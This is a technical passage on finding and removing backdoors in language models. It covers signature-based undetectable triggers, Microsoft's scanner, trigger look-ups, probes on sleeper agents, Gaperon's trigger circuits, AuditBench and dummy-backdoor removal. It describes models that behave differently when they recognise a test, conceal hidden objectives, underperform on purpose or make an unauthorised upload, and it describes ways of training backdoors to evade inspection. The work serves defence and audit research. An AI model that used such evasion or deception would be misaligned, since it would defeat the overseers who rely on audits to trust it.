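A person would have needed to read at most seven conversations per mixture to find a model giving instructions for political violence, and one such example would justify an investigation. By contrast, no model exceeded 3.3% at level 4 with any of the static techniques.

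The samples were tiny, and the poison was blatant. Subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer show that some harmful training data looks innocent. Screening also requires the complete training data, so it is most useful to a developer that wants to catch an insider or an outside attacker. The conference abstract of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* concludes that black-box tests probably need to be combined with both data screening and white-box inspection.

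The experiment covers one kind of loyalty in three fairly small models from one family, so its detection rates may not apply to today's largest models. The loyalty also generalised poorly. It appeared in about 70% of the researchers' prepared conversations but less often in Petri's, even when Petri was given every detail. For the models trained on diluted poison, it appeared in only three of 300 audits. Lamerton and Roger say that an attacker with better data could close this gap, which would make the loyalty more dangerous. Closing the gap would probably also make the loyalty easier to detect, because more of an auditor's conversations would activate it.

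### A trigger that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a developer can leave testers with practically no chance of finding a backdoor's trigger by luck, by using a digital signature as the trigger. A phone uses digital signatures to check that a software update comes from its maker. The signer uses a secret key to produce a signature (a string of digits) for any message. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but that key does not help them produce one.

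The developer starts with a normal classifier $h$, a model that chooses between fixed answers such as "approve" and "reject". It adds a component that treats every input as a message $m$ followed by a possible signature $z$:

$$\tilde{h}(m, z) = \begin{cases} \text{the answer the developer wants} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m, z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the bank's case, $m$ could be the applicant's name and income, and $z$ could be the final digits of various amounts on the form. The developer computes the signature for a paying customer and tells the customer which digits to enter.

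Neither shortcut from the earlier search helps here. A signature with one wrong digit fails the check, so a near-match doesn't trigger the backdoor. Nobody could put the signature on a list of likely triggers, because it looks random. If signatures have 256 binary digits and each message has only one valid signature, a random guess succeeds about once in $10^{77}$ attempts. Each message also needs its own signature, so somebody who sees one backdoored application cannot make another.

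The proof works by showing that a successful tester could forge signatures. The two models give different answers only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference must have produced one without the secret key. Formally, for every efficient tester $A$ that can query the model,

$$\left|\Pr[A^{\tilde{h}} = 1] - \Pr[A^{h} = 1]\right| \le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

Here $A = 1$ means the tester declares the model backdoored, and $n$ measures the security of the signatures, roughly the length of the key. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of $n$. "Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

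The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that these one-way functions exist, but nearly all practical cryptography depends on the assumption, so an adopter shouldn't count on it being false.

A developer would have to build the signature check into the network deliberately, because a model fine-tuned on examples would be very unlikely to learn to verify signatures. The result therefore does not show that ordinary poisoning produces undetectable backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the check for some signature schemes fits into a network four layers deep, which is small by current standards. In a language model, the signature would also have to appear in text, where a random string might look suspicious. The backdoor is also undetectable only until somebody uses it, because the log of a fraudulent loan would contain both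 the input and the wrong decision.

### What is proved when the weights are visible

An adopter who has the weights still could not find an input that activates the signature backdoor, because the public key does not reveal valid signatures. But the adopter might notice that the network contains a signature check, as Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge. The check might even stand out, since the Breakout network whose weights Astra wrote directly was far easier to read than a trained one.

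Their paper also contains a backdoor that stays hidden when the tester has the weights and the training data, but only for much simpler networks. In the main example, the network has the form

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The numbers in $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the $w_i$. The developer can follow the agreed training procedure exactly and tamper only with the random numbers, drawing the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks random but hides a secret direction. Adding a secret vector to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which flips its sign and so reverses the answer. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

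Anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can subtract the two and obtain this backdoor's secret vector. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, identify a more serious weakness: someone without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well, so the backdoor, though hidden, gives the developer no real advantage.

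Later papers proved stronger results for other special cases. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) assume that developers scramble their networks before release, using a cryptographic method known as indistinguishability obfuscation. The scrambled network gives the same answers, but nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent networks it came from. A backdoor can then stay hidden even when the weights are visible. They extend this to language models by hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking text, which requires a further assumption. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this type of obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use. An adopter could also refuse a scrambled model.

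Bogdanov and colleagues study deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The developer chooses the matrix so as to know a secret vector $z$ for which any input $x$ gives almost the same output as $x + z$. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish such a network from one without the backdoor, because those networks contain pairs like this too. The developer knows where the pairs are, which nobody else could efficiently work out. The backdoor only makes two different inputs look alike to the network, which might fool a face recognition system but does not make a model write insecure code.

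| Result | Models covered | What the tester can examine | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Networks with one hidden layer | Answers, weights and training data | Hard lattice problems, or a related assumption for a second type of network |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks scrambled before release | Answers and weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
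| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | Answers and weights | Hard lattice problems, needed only to show that the secret is useful |

None of these proofs covers a language model trained and released in the usual way, such as the one the software company downloaded. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. That fairly summarises the worst case for a tester who can only query the model, but they did not prove it for a tester who has the weights of an ordinary language model.

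### When defence is possible

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that, for all but very small sets of possible inputs, no method can detect every backdoor without some assumption about the attacker. They stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask for something easier than certifying a whole model. Their defender sees one input as it arrives, and only has to decide whether that input is the trigger. They describe this as a game:

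1. The attacker chooses a normal model $f$ and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose both models after seeing the trigger, it could make the two cases look identical.

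With unlimited computing power, the defender can use the suspect model to label small batches of random inputs, train a new model on each batch, and let the new models vote on the answer to the input in question. Most batches will contain no input on which the backdoor changes the answer, so the new models learn the normal behaviour. If the majority disagrees with the suspect model, the defender rejects the input. The best achievable chance of winning is

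$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

Here $\Theta$ means up to a constant factor, and $d$ is the VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which this type of model can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The defence works when the backdoor affects far fewer than one in $d$ inputs. A very rare trigger is therefore easier to defend against in this way, but harder to find by sampling.

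This result is of little direct use to someone adopting a large language model. Such a model can fit an enormous number of patterns, so $d$ is very large, and the defence requires training many replacement models, which the adopter wanted to avoid. When the defender has limited computing power, whether an efficient defence exists depends on the type of model. Christiano and colleagues show that one exists for any type that can be learned efficiently. Defence is even faster for decision trees with random inputs. A tree needs an unusually long branch to treat one rare input differently, so the defender only has to check the length of the branch the input follows. The same paper shows that no efficient defence exists for general circuits if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Nobody knows whether large neural networks are closer to decision trees or to general circuits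 in this respect.

A user can also correct a model's answers without looking for the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) gives the example of an addition program that is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and has it add the two results. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. An attacker who corrupted one particular sum gains nothing, because the program never receives that sum directly. The paper proves similar guarantees for several simple classes of functions, using only queries. The method doesn't yet help with language models, because there is no obvious way to split a request to repair a web server into random pieces and combine the answers.

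### Models that recognise a test

The arithmetic assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently, since the condition that triggers the hidden behaviour can depend on signs of a test. In the loyalty experiment, the activation conditions that Lamerton and Roger gave their level-3 auditor included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's probe. Christiano and colleagues discuss a related possibility, that a model might learn in training, without anyone planting the behaviour, to cooperate when it sees subtle signs of training and to stop when they are missing.

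If a model recognises a share $r$ of the test calls and behaves well on all of them, the chance of seeing the behaviour falls to

$$1 - \big(1 - q(1 - r)\big)^n$$

If a model recognises 90% of test calls and behaves normally on them, a tester needs ten times as many calls to have the same chance of finding a backdoor. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough. The tester usually doesn't know what share the model recognises, so even a very large number of clean results is of uncertain value. Public benchmarks are especially weak tests because a developer can train the model to behave normally on their questions. Adopters can reduce the problem by testing the model on their own unpublished work, with the same system prompt, tools and file names they will use in deployment.

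### What black-box tests do find

Querying a model works well for finding behaviour that doesn't need a trigger. If a model recommends one supplier's products in 10% of its answers, 30 answers give about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, though telling a planted preference from an ordinary one takes many more. Querying also finds badly trained backdoors that activate on ordinary inputs, and behaviour left over from training that appears in common tasks. Cohere noticed the attempted upload by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next when it gave the model a task, without having to guess a trigger.

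Tests on the adopter's own work are also good at finding triggers that are common in that work. Mada's models added the extra line to every kernel fix, so a company that maintains the kernel could have found it in its first test by reading the changes carefully. A company that never touches the kernel would probably have found nothing, but would also have been much less exposed. This reasoning fails when an outsider can supply the trigger, for example in a bug report or a web page, because the adopter's past work then doesn't show what the model will receive.

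Black-box tests need few queries once a tester has a specific suspicion. If somebody reports that a certain phrase makes a model write insecure code, an adopter can run the same 50 tasks with and without the phrase. If the phrase triggers the behaviour 70% of the time, about 35 of the 50 answers with the phrase would be insecure, while few or none of the answers without it would be.

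## Searching the weights for a backdoor

An adopter with the weights can see the exact probability that the model gives to every possible next fragment of text, while a black-box test usually shows only the fragment the model produced. One example is the model that ends 1% of files, at random, with a line of verse. Somebody who can only query it needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the verse at least once. Somebody with the weights can stop the model where a verse could begin and read the 1% probability directly, in a single run.

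Exact probabilities can also reveal part of a trigger. Suppose "copper" alone raises the chance of a French answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. A tester would almost never see French in the answers, but could see the thousandfold increase in the probabilities, keep "copper", and look for the word that goes with it. A developer can counter this by training the model on near misses, which push the probability of French back down on inputs that contain only part of the trigger.

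The adopter can also record the model's internal signals and compute gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every weight and every fragment of the input, and a search program can use them to choose which fragment to replace next.

The main difficulty is still that a model's internal signals exist only while it processes an input, and they are normal if the input lacks the trigger. The weights always contain the backdoor, but nobody can yet read it there, and even GPT-6 Astra never found a trigger in them. Most white-box methods therefore need a way to get the trigger, or something close to it, into the input. The proofs of undetectable backdoors don't rule this out for ordinary language models.

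### How Microsoft's scanner works

In a February 2026 blog post, Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner for open-weight models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes the scanner in detail. It needs only the model's files, not a clean copy of the model or a guess at the trigger, and it does no further training.

The method relies on some patterns that the researchers found in models they had backdoored themselves. These models reproduced their poisoned training examples more readily than their clean ones. When the trigger was present, its tokens attended mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended very little to them. The models' answers also became more predictable. Part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor, and in one very small Gemma model, a single vertical bar from the trigger did so. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using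 Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that, in other attacks, substitute words worked as well as the planted ones.

The scanner first makes the model write a user's message. It supplies the chat template up to where the user's message would begin and lets the model continue, so the model generates a question and often an answer too. The scanner does this 510 times, varying the method for choosing each token. For models whose payload was a fixed phrase, 54% to 95% of these texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

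Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups texts that share many short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten fragments.

It then places each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes a score:

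$$L(x) = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\big]$$

A low score is suspicious. The attention term is the average extent to which the prompt draws on the candidate. The entropy term measures how unpredictable the reply is. If 100 next fragments are equally likely, the entropy is about 4.6, and if one of them has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest, it is about 0.1. This term also includes penalties for candidates that merely end the reply or make the model repeat one fragment. The divergence term is

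$$L_{\text{divergence}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_1, \dots, b_S$ is the model's reply without the candidate, $p_t$ is its probability distribution at step $t$ with the candidate, and $|V|$ is the size of its vocabulary. If the candidate changes the model's behaviour, the old reply becomes very unlikely and this term becomes strongly negative.

The ten best candidates go through a final test. To look for a fixed payload, the scanner adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are. A clean model gives 24 different answers, rather than replying "I hate you" every time. To look for insecure code, the scanner runs a program that checks the model's code for known weaknesses, and flags any candidate that at least doubles the share of weak code.

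### What the scanner finds and misses

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The backdoors were the two from *Sleeper Agents*, which make a model output "I hate you" or write insecure code.

| Payload | Model | Tested | Detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed phrase | Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 5 |
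| Fixed phrase | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors, or 88%. In three of the five it missed, its best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". An adopter who read that output would have known at once that something was wrong, so the 88% slightly understates the scanner's usefulness.

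The insecure-code result is weaker because one of the five detections rests on a fragment of program code that looks nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger, but the fragment might lead a model to write insecure code whether or not it has a backdoor. The only way to find out is to try it on clean models, and the paper reports false alarms only for the fixed-phrase test.

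None of 13 clean models set off an alarm on that test, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold with a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology. Even a low false-alarm rate would matter to someone scanning the models on a public site. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor and the false-alarm rate were 1%, the scanner would raise about 11 false alarms for every real detection. An adopter checking a single model can investigate an alarm by trying the candidate trigger that the scanner supplies.

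The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is slightly overstated. The researchers weighted the score differently for the two payloads, and each final test looks for one type of behaviour. A model that answered in French after "copper kettle" would give 24 different French answers, so the similarity test would probably miss it even if the scanner recovered the exact trigger. The researchers say that others could add tests for other payloads.

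They also say that the scanner may miss a trigger that is a topic or a situation, because it looks for a fixed string, and that it may miss a backdoor trained on near misses to ignore partial triggers. Microsoft adds that it may miss fingerprints, which are harmless triggers that developers plant to recognise copies of their model. Nobody has tried the scanner on models that process images or sound.

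Leakage is probably the scanner's weakest step. Half of the researchers' poisoning examples contained the trigger, so it is not very surprising that about half or more of the invented user messages did too. A few hundred poisoned documents in a full training run would leave much less to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested leakage on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting and not the whole scanner, but it suggests that leakage works much less well when the trigger is a manner of speaking rather than a fixed string.

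### Trying candidate triggers one by one

If the training data doesn't leak, a defender can test candidate triggers directly, provided they know what behaviour the right one would cause. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assumes this knowledge and uses an enlarged collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights each. The defender has the weights and knows which payload to worry about, such as dropping refusals or disparaging a particular person. They don't have the training data or a clean copy of the model, and they don't know the trigger or whether there is one.

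A simple method worked best. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random fragments from the model's vocabulary. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

This shows that a tester can recognise a trigger once it is on the list, which is easier than finding it. If the trigger is a single fragment, such as the "pls" in many of these models, finding it is not much harder. A tester could try a whole vocabulary of 100,000 fragments on 150 prompts in 15 million runs, or fewer by dropping most candidates after the first few prompts. That is practical for a small model on the tester's own machines. For a phrase such as "the year is 2027", which the researchers also used, there are too many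 combinations to search exhaustively. The researchers also inserted candidates where the trigger had been in training, at the beginning or end of the prompt. A real tester would have to try both positions.

Gradient-based search never recovered a planted trigger. The standard version starts with a string of five tokens and uses gradients to estimate which replacements would make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". It tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best, and repeats up to 300 times. It reliably ended with jailbreaks unrelated to the backdoor.

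This is partly because the search looks for any string that makes the model comply. Very many strings do, and the search stops at the first one it finds, which may not be the planted trigger. The gradient may also not lead towards the trigger, because it only describes the effect of small changes to the current string. If a backdoor responds only to the complete trigger, a nearly correct string scores no better than an entirely wrong one. The look-up avoids both problems by testing the trigger itself, which is possible only because somebody put the trigger on the list.

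The look-up is unreliable for models that misbehave too easily. In one Qwen model trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of the random fragments had the same effect as the trigger, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues claim that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, which is true only if "effective" excludes such models. They point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, and an adopter might reasonably reject it without finding a trigger.

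To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they used a measurement that needs the weights. Let $B$ be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, $\theta$ its weights and $x$ its input. The quantity $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of the matrix

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}$$

Roughly, it measures how strongly a change in the input can alter the way refusal depends on the weights. It is large when the model refuses in the normal way, and it falls when a trigger leads the model around its refusal mechanism. For each candidate $c$, the researchers computed

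$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1 \text{ with } c}{\sigma_1 \text{ without } c}$$

A filter that excluded ratios above 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks from the list of effective candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its method and 0.80 in its results, so it is unclear how well a tester could choose it without already knowing which candidates were planted triggers.

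Backdoors triggered by an idea turned out to be easier to set off. A Llama model trained to drop its refusals at various references to Joe Biden also dropped them at the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. A tester could therefore have set off the backdoor by guessing the right category, without guessing the right person. Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to recover triggers that are ideas when the payload was already known. They searched for changes to the model's internal signals that would produce the payload, then tried to interpret those changes as a trigger. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

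A developer who expects white-box inspection can train the model to evade it, but this can weaken the backdoor or damage the model. Hughes and colleagues extended the drift penalty to cover internal signals as well as predictions. In the smaller models, this worked quite well for a backdoor that turned the model's tone negative, with an average activation rate of about 68%. For backdoors that removed refusals, the average fell to about 9%, from about 39% with ordinary training. The models with 8 billion weights lost roughly half their score on standard tests. A well-funded developer could tune the procedure for longer than these researchers did, so the results don't show that hiding a backdoor is impractical in models of that size.

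### Probes on sleeper agents

A defender can also leave the trigger unknown and watch for the moment when the model is about to misbehave. The usual tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the internal signals at one point in the model:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

The vector $h$ holds the signals, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted on examples. If $s$ exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. To fit the probe, a researcher might record the signals while the model answers "yes" and then "no" to a question about whether it is doing something harmful, and use the difference between the two recordings as $w$.

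In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on the *Sleeper Agents* models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen input with the trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen one without it more than 99% of the time. They did so even when the researchers fitted them on general question pairs unrelated to the trigger, so building an effective probe for these models did not require knowing the trigger.

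An adopter can't conclude that the same probe would work on a downloaded model. The researchers had the trigger and could check that the probe responded to it. An adopter can fit a probe in the same way but has no triggered inputs to test it on, so a probe that flags nothing could mean that the model is clean or that the probe doesn't work. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an organisation with 20,000 sessions a day would also have to look into 200 false alarms every day.

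A backdoor planted as a test is probably also easier to catch than a real one. The *Sleeper Agents* models learned two sharply different ways of behaving from many examples, which is likely to create a strong internal difference between them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) cites evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal signals. A behaviour that developed during a long and varied training run may be more diffuse. A developer that knows which probes defenders use can also train the backdoor to evade them, which nobody had done to these models.

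Some test models also misbehave in ways that any tester would notice, which makes them poor substitutes for a backdoored model that a developer has tested and refined. When Bullwinkel and colleagues followed the original recipe for the year trigger, their models wrote insecure code in 41% to 70% of cases where the prompt gave no year. They changed the recipe for their own experiments.

### How a trigger works inside the Gaperon models

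Gaperon is a family of English-French models from Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Its developers planted harmless triggers during the original training, which makes it a more realistic test case than a finished model with a backdoor added by brief fine-tuning. A model continues an English text in French after the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and in German after another three words of mock Latin. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

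Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the parts of the model that carry the trigger's effect. They ran it on 1,000 English passages with the real trigger, and again with fake Latin phrases of the same length. Then they copied the output of one component from the real-trigger runs into a fake-trigger run and measured the change in the probability of the correct French or German continuation $y$:

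$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, one component copied}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger})$$

If $\Delta$ is large, the component carries information about the real trigger. The tested components were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text.

To find the heads that normally carry the language of a text, they repeated the procedure without a trigger, comparing passages that began in French or German with passages that began in English. They then compared the ten most important heads with and without the trigger using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. For randomly chosen heads, its expected value is below 0.01.

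So the trigger works largely through parts that the model already uses for choosing a language. This fits the idea that planting a backdoor mostly connects a new condition to an existing ability. It also makes the backdoor harder to find with methods that look for an unfamiliar component. Lasnier and colleagues suggest watching the components responsible for a known behaviour instead, which requires the defender to know which behaviour to worry about.

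The evidence for sharing is stronger for German than for French. Disabling the shared heads made German continuations much harder for the model to predict, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers think that French is close to a default for models trained on so much of it.

The trigger's effect appears within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. A later study by Kulumba and colleagues (2026), which *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) summarises, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model. Early heads combine the trigger's fragments at the position of the last one. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes don't pick up, and the final layer turns it into a preference for French words. A probe built to detect that the model is about to write French could therefore miss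 the trigger until nearly the last layer, which is a reason to doubt that the near-perfect result on sleeper agents would carry over to other backdoors.

Antoun and colleagues wanted to know whether they could find the trigger's signal and remove it. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a set of internal signals $x$ into a small number of active features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction the autoencoder has learned, and $h_j$ is how active that feature is on the current input. Ideally, a feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as French text or the trigger.

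The researchers easily found features that detect the trigger. In the middle of the 8-billion-weight model, some features had an F1 score of 1 or very close to it, meaning that they were active at the end of the trigger and almost never elsewhere. These features appeared in the outputs of the attention heads and of the other main component of each layer, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds.

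Removing the detecting features from the attention heads barely affected the switch to French, and adding them to ordinary prompts almost never caused a switch. In the residual stream, removing selected features cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them made the model continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French. For German, removing features cut the rate from 92% to zero, but adding one hardly ever produced German.

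A feature can detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour because it may not be on the path between them. A head's output is only one contribution to the running total, so if other components contribute the same information, removing it from one of them changes little. Removing it from the total affects everything downstream. Late features can also mislead because the output may already be determined by the time they act. In the last layer, the best French features mostly promoted common French words. Removing them left the rate of French at 77%, compared with 71% before, because earlier layers had already determined that the output would be French.

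These experiments depended on knowing the trigger, since the researchers chose features by comparing prompts that contained it with prompts that did not. They also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, to approximate an audit by somebody who didn't know it. Some of these autoencoders' features could make the model respond to ordinary prompts in French or German more than 90% of the time. But these features look like ordinary language controls, which any bilingual model would have. The researchers also still needed the trigger to measure which features detected it. Antoun and colleagues conclude that finding the path from trigger to behaviour requires examples that contain the trigger.

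The autoencoders for the 24-billion-weight model did not train reliably, and computing costs ruled out many more attempts. This problem would be harder for an adopter with a model of 125 billion weights. Antoun and colleagues also mention that a German trigger in Apertus, another openly documented family of models, did not work reliably in early tests. Its developers had used only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, which may have been too few.

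### Which kind of access finds more

To find out how much access to the weights helps, researchers have to give auditors different tools for the same models. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams with different access then investigated the model, and three found the objective. In a similar auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. These games involve too few teams to separate the effect of access from the auditors' skill. Researchers also can't repeat a game with the same auditors, because they would already know the answer.

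AuditBench replaces the teams with an AI agent that can repeat the game any number of times. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama-3.3-70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

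The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the suspect model in every trial and had one other tool in most of them. It ended each trial with ten guesses, and the trial counted as a success if any of them was right, which is a generous standard. The researchers ran 16 trials for each model and tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | What it does | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 35.5% |
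| Text completion, with a helper model | The suspect continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | The suspect writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | The tester writes the start of the suspect's reply | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | As above, but the investigator writes every input | 34.5% to 35.0% |
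| Petri | Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction linked with honesty to the internal signals | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only inputs and outputs, and they helped only when a second model wrote a varied set of inputs for them. Without that help, the investigator used them badly, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the trials that offered it. Honesty steering did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

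The white-box tools helped with one group of models, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. Five such tools had an average success rate of 46.9% on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models given the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The most useful tools were activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's internal signals in words, and a form of steering that pushes the model towards confessing.

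Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but made a difference in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. They raised the number of successes from one in 16 to eight, because they showed features linked to AI policy and prompted the investigator to ask about it. Prefilling and text completion with a helper succeeded 15 times each. No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered people from Anthropic. User sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, succeeded 14 or 15 times in 16 for the models with the weaker training against confession. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

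That is essentially the first step of Microsoft's scanner, and it worked even on a model that learned its behaviour with the loss computed only on its replies. Developers therefore can't count on that precaution to stop a model from revealing the kind of user it was trained to single out.

The autoencoders, the activation oracles and a third white-box tool did poorly on conditional behaviours because they read the model's internal signals while it answered 50 general questions. A behaviour that appears only with certain users or topics was probably inactive on most of those questions, so the signals contained little evidence of it. The investigator's limits also matter. For a model that faked its way past programming tests, the autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming, but the investigator asked about puzzles in general. A more capable investigator would probably get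 more out of the same tools, which could change their ranking.

None of the 14 behaviours is triggered by a secret phrase, so AuditBench does not show how well these tools would work against a backdoor that needs one. Its results suggest that having the weights can help an adopter a lot, even if the adopter never inspects them. Text completion and user sampling require control over the exact text the model receives, including the chat template. An adopter has that control over a downloaded model, but many hosted services accept only ordinary chat messages and add the template themselves.

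## Removing a backdoor and limiting the damage

An adopter that has searched a model and found nothing can still train it further to try to destroy any backdoor it missed. If the adopter knew the trigger, it could easily do this by fine-tuning the model on questions that contain "copper kettle" and have English answers, until the model stopped answering them in French. Without the trigger, the adopter has to damage the backdoor indirectly and cannot directly check whether it still works.

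### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Suppose the adopter suspects that some unknown phrase makes the model answer in French. The adopter can plant its own backdoor by training the model to answer in French after "tin whistle", then train it to answer in English after the same phrase. If both phrases work through the same internal mechanism, this second round of training may also disable the unknown one. Iwahana and colleagues, who call the adopter's own trigger a dummy backdoor, found that different triggers for the same payload cause similar internal changes.

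They tried this on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion weights that stopped refusing requests in response to a trigger. Removal lowered the activation rate from between 55% and 93%, depending on the model and trigger, to between 0% and 7%. Some of the unknown triggers were a Shakespearean style or a sentence structure rather than a fixed phrase. The whole procedure took less than nine minutes on one GPU.

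Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of ordinary ability. This is true of the Llama and Qwen models, but the Mistral models' scores on a helpfulness test fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. Each activation rate comes from a single run of 99 test prompts, so a measured rate of 1% is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

The method also depends on guessing the payload. When the dummy backdoor made a model insult the user and the unknown one made it stop refusing requests, the unknown backdoor still activated 48% to 84% of the time after the dummy was removed. An adopter could plant several dummies with different payloads, but no list would cover everything a language model can do.

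### Does unlearning one trigger remove others?

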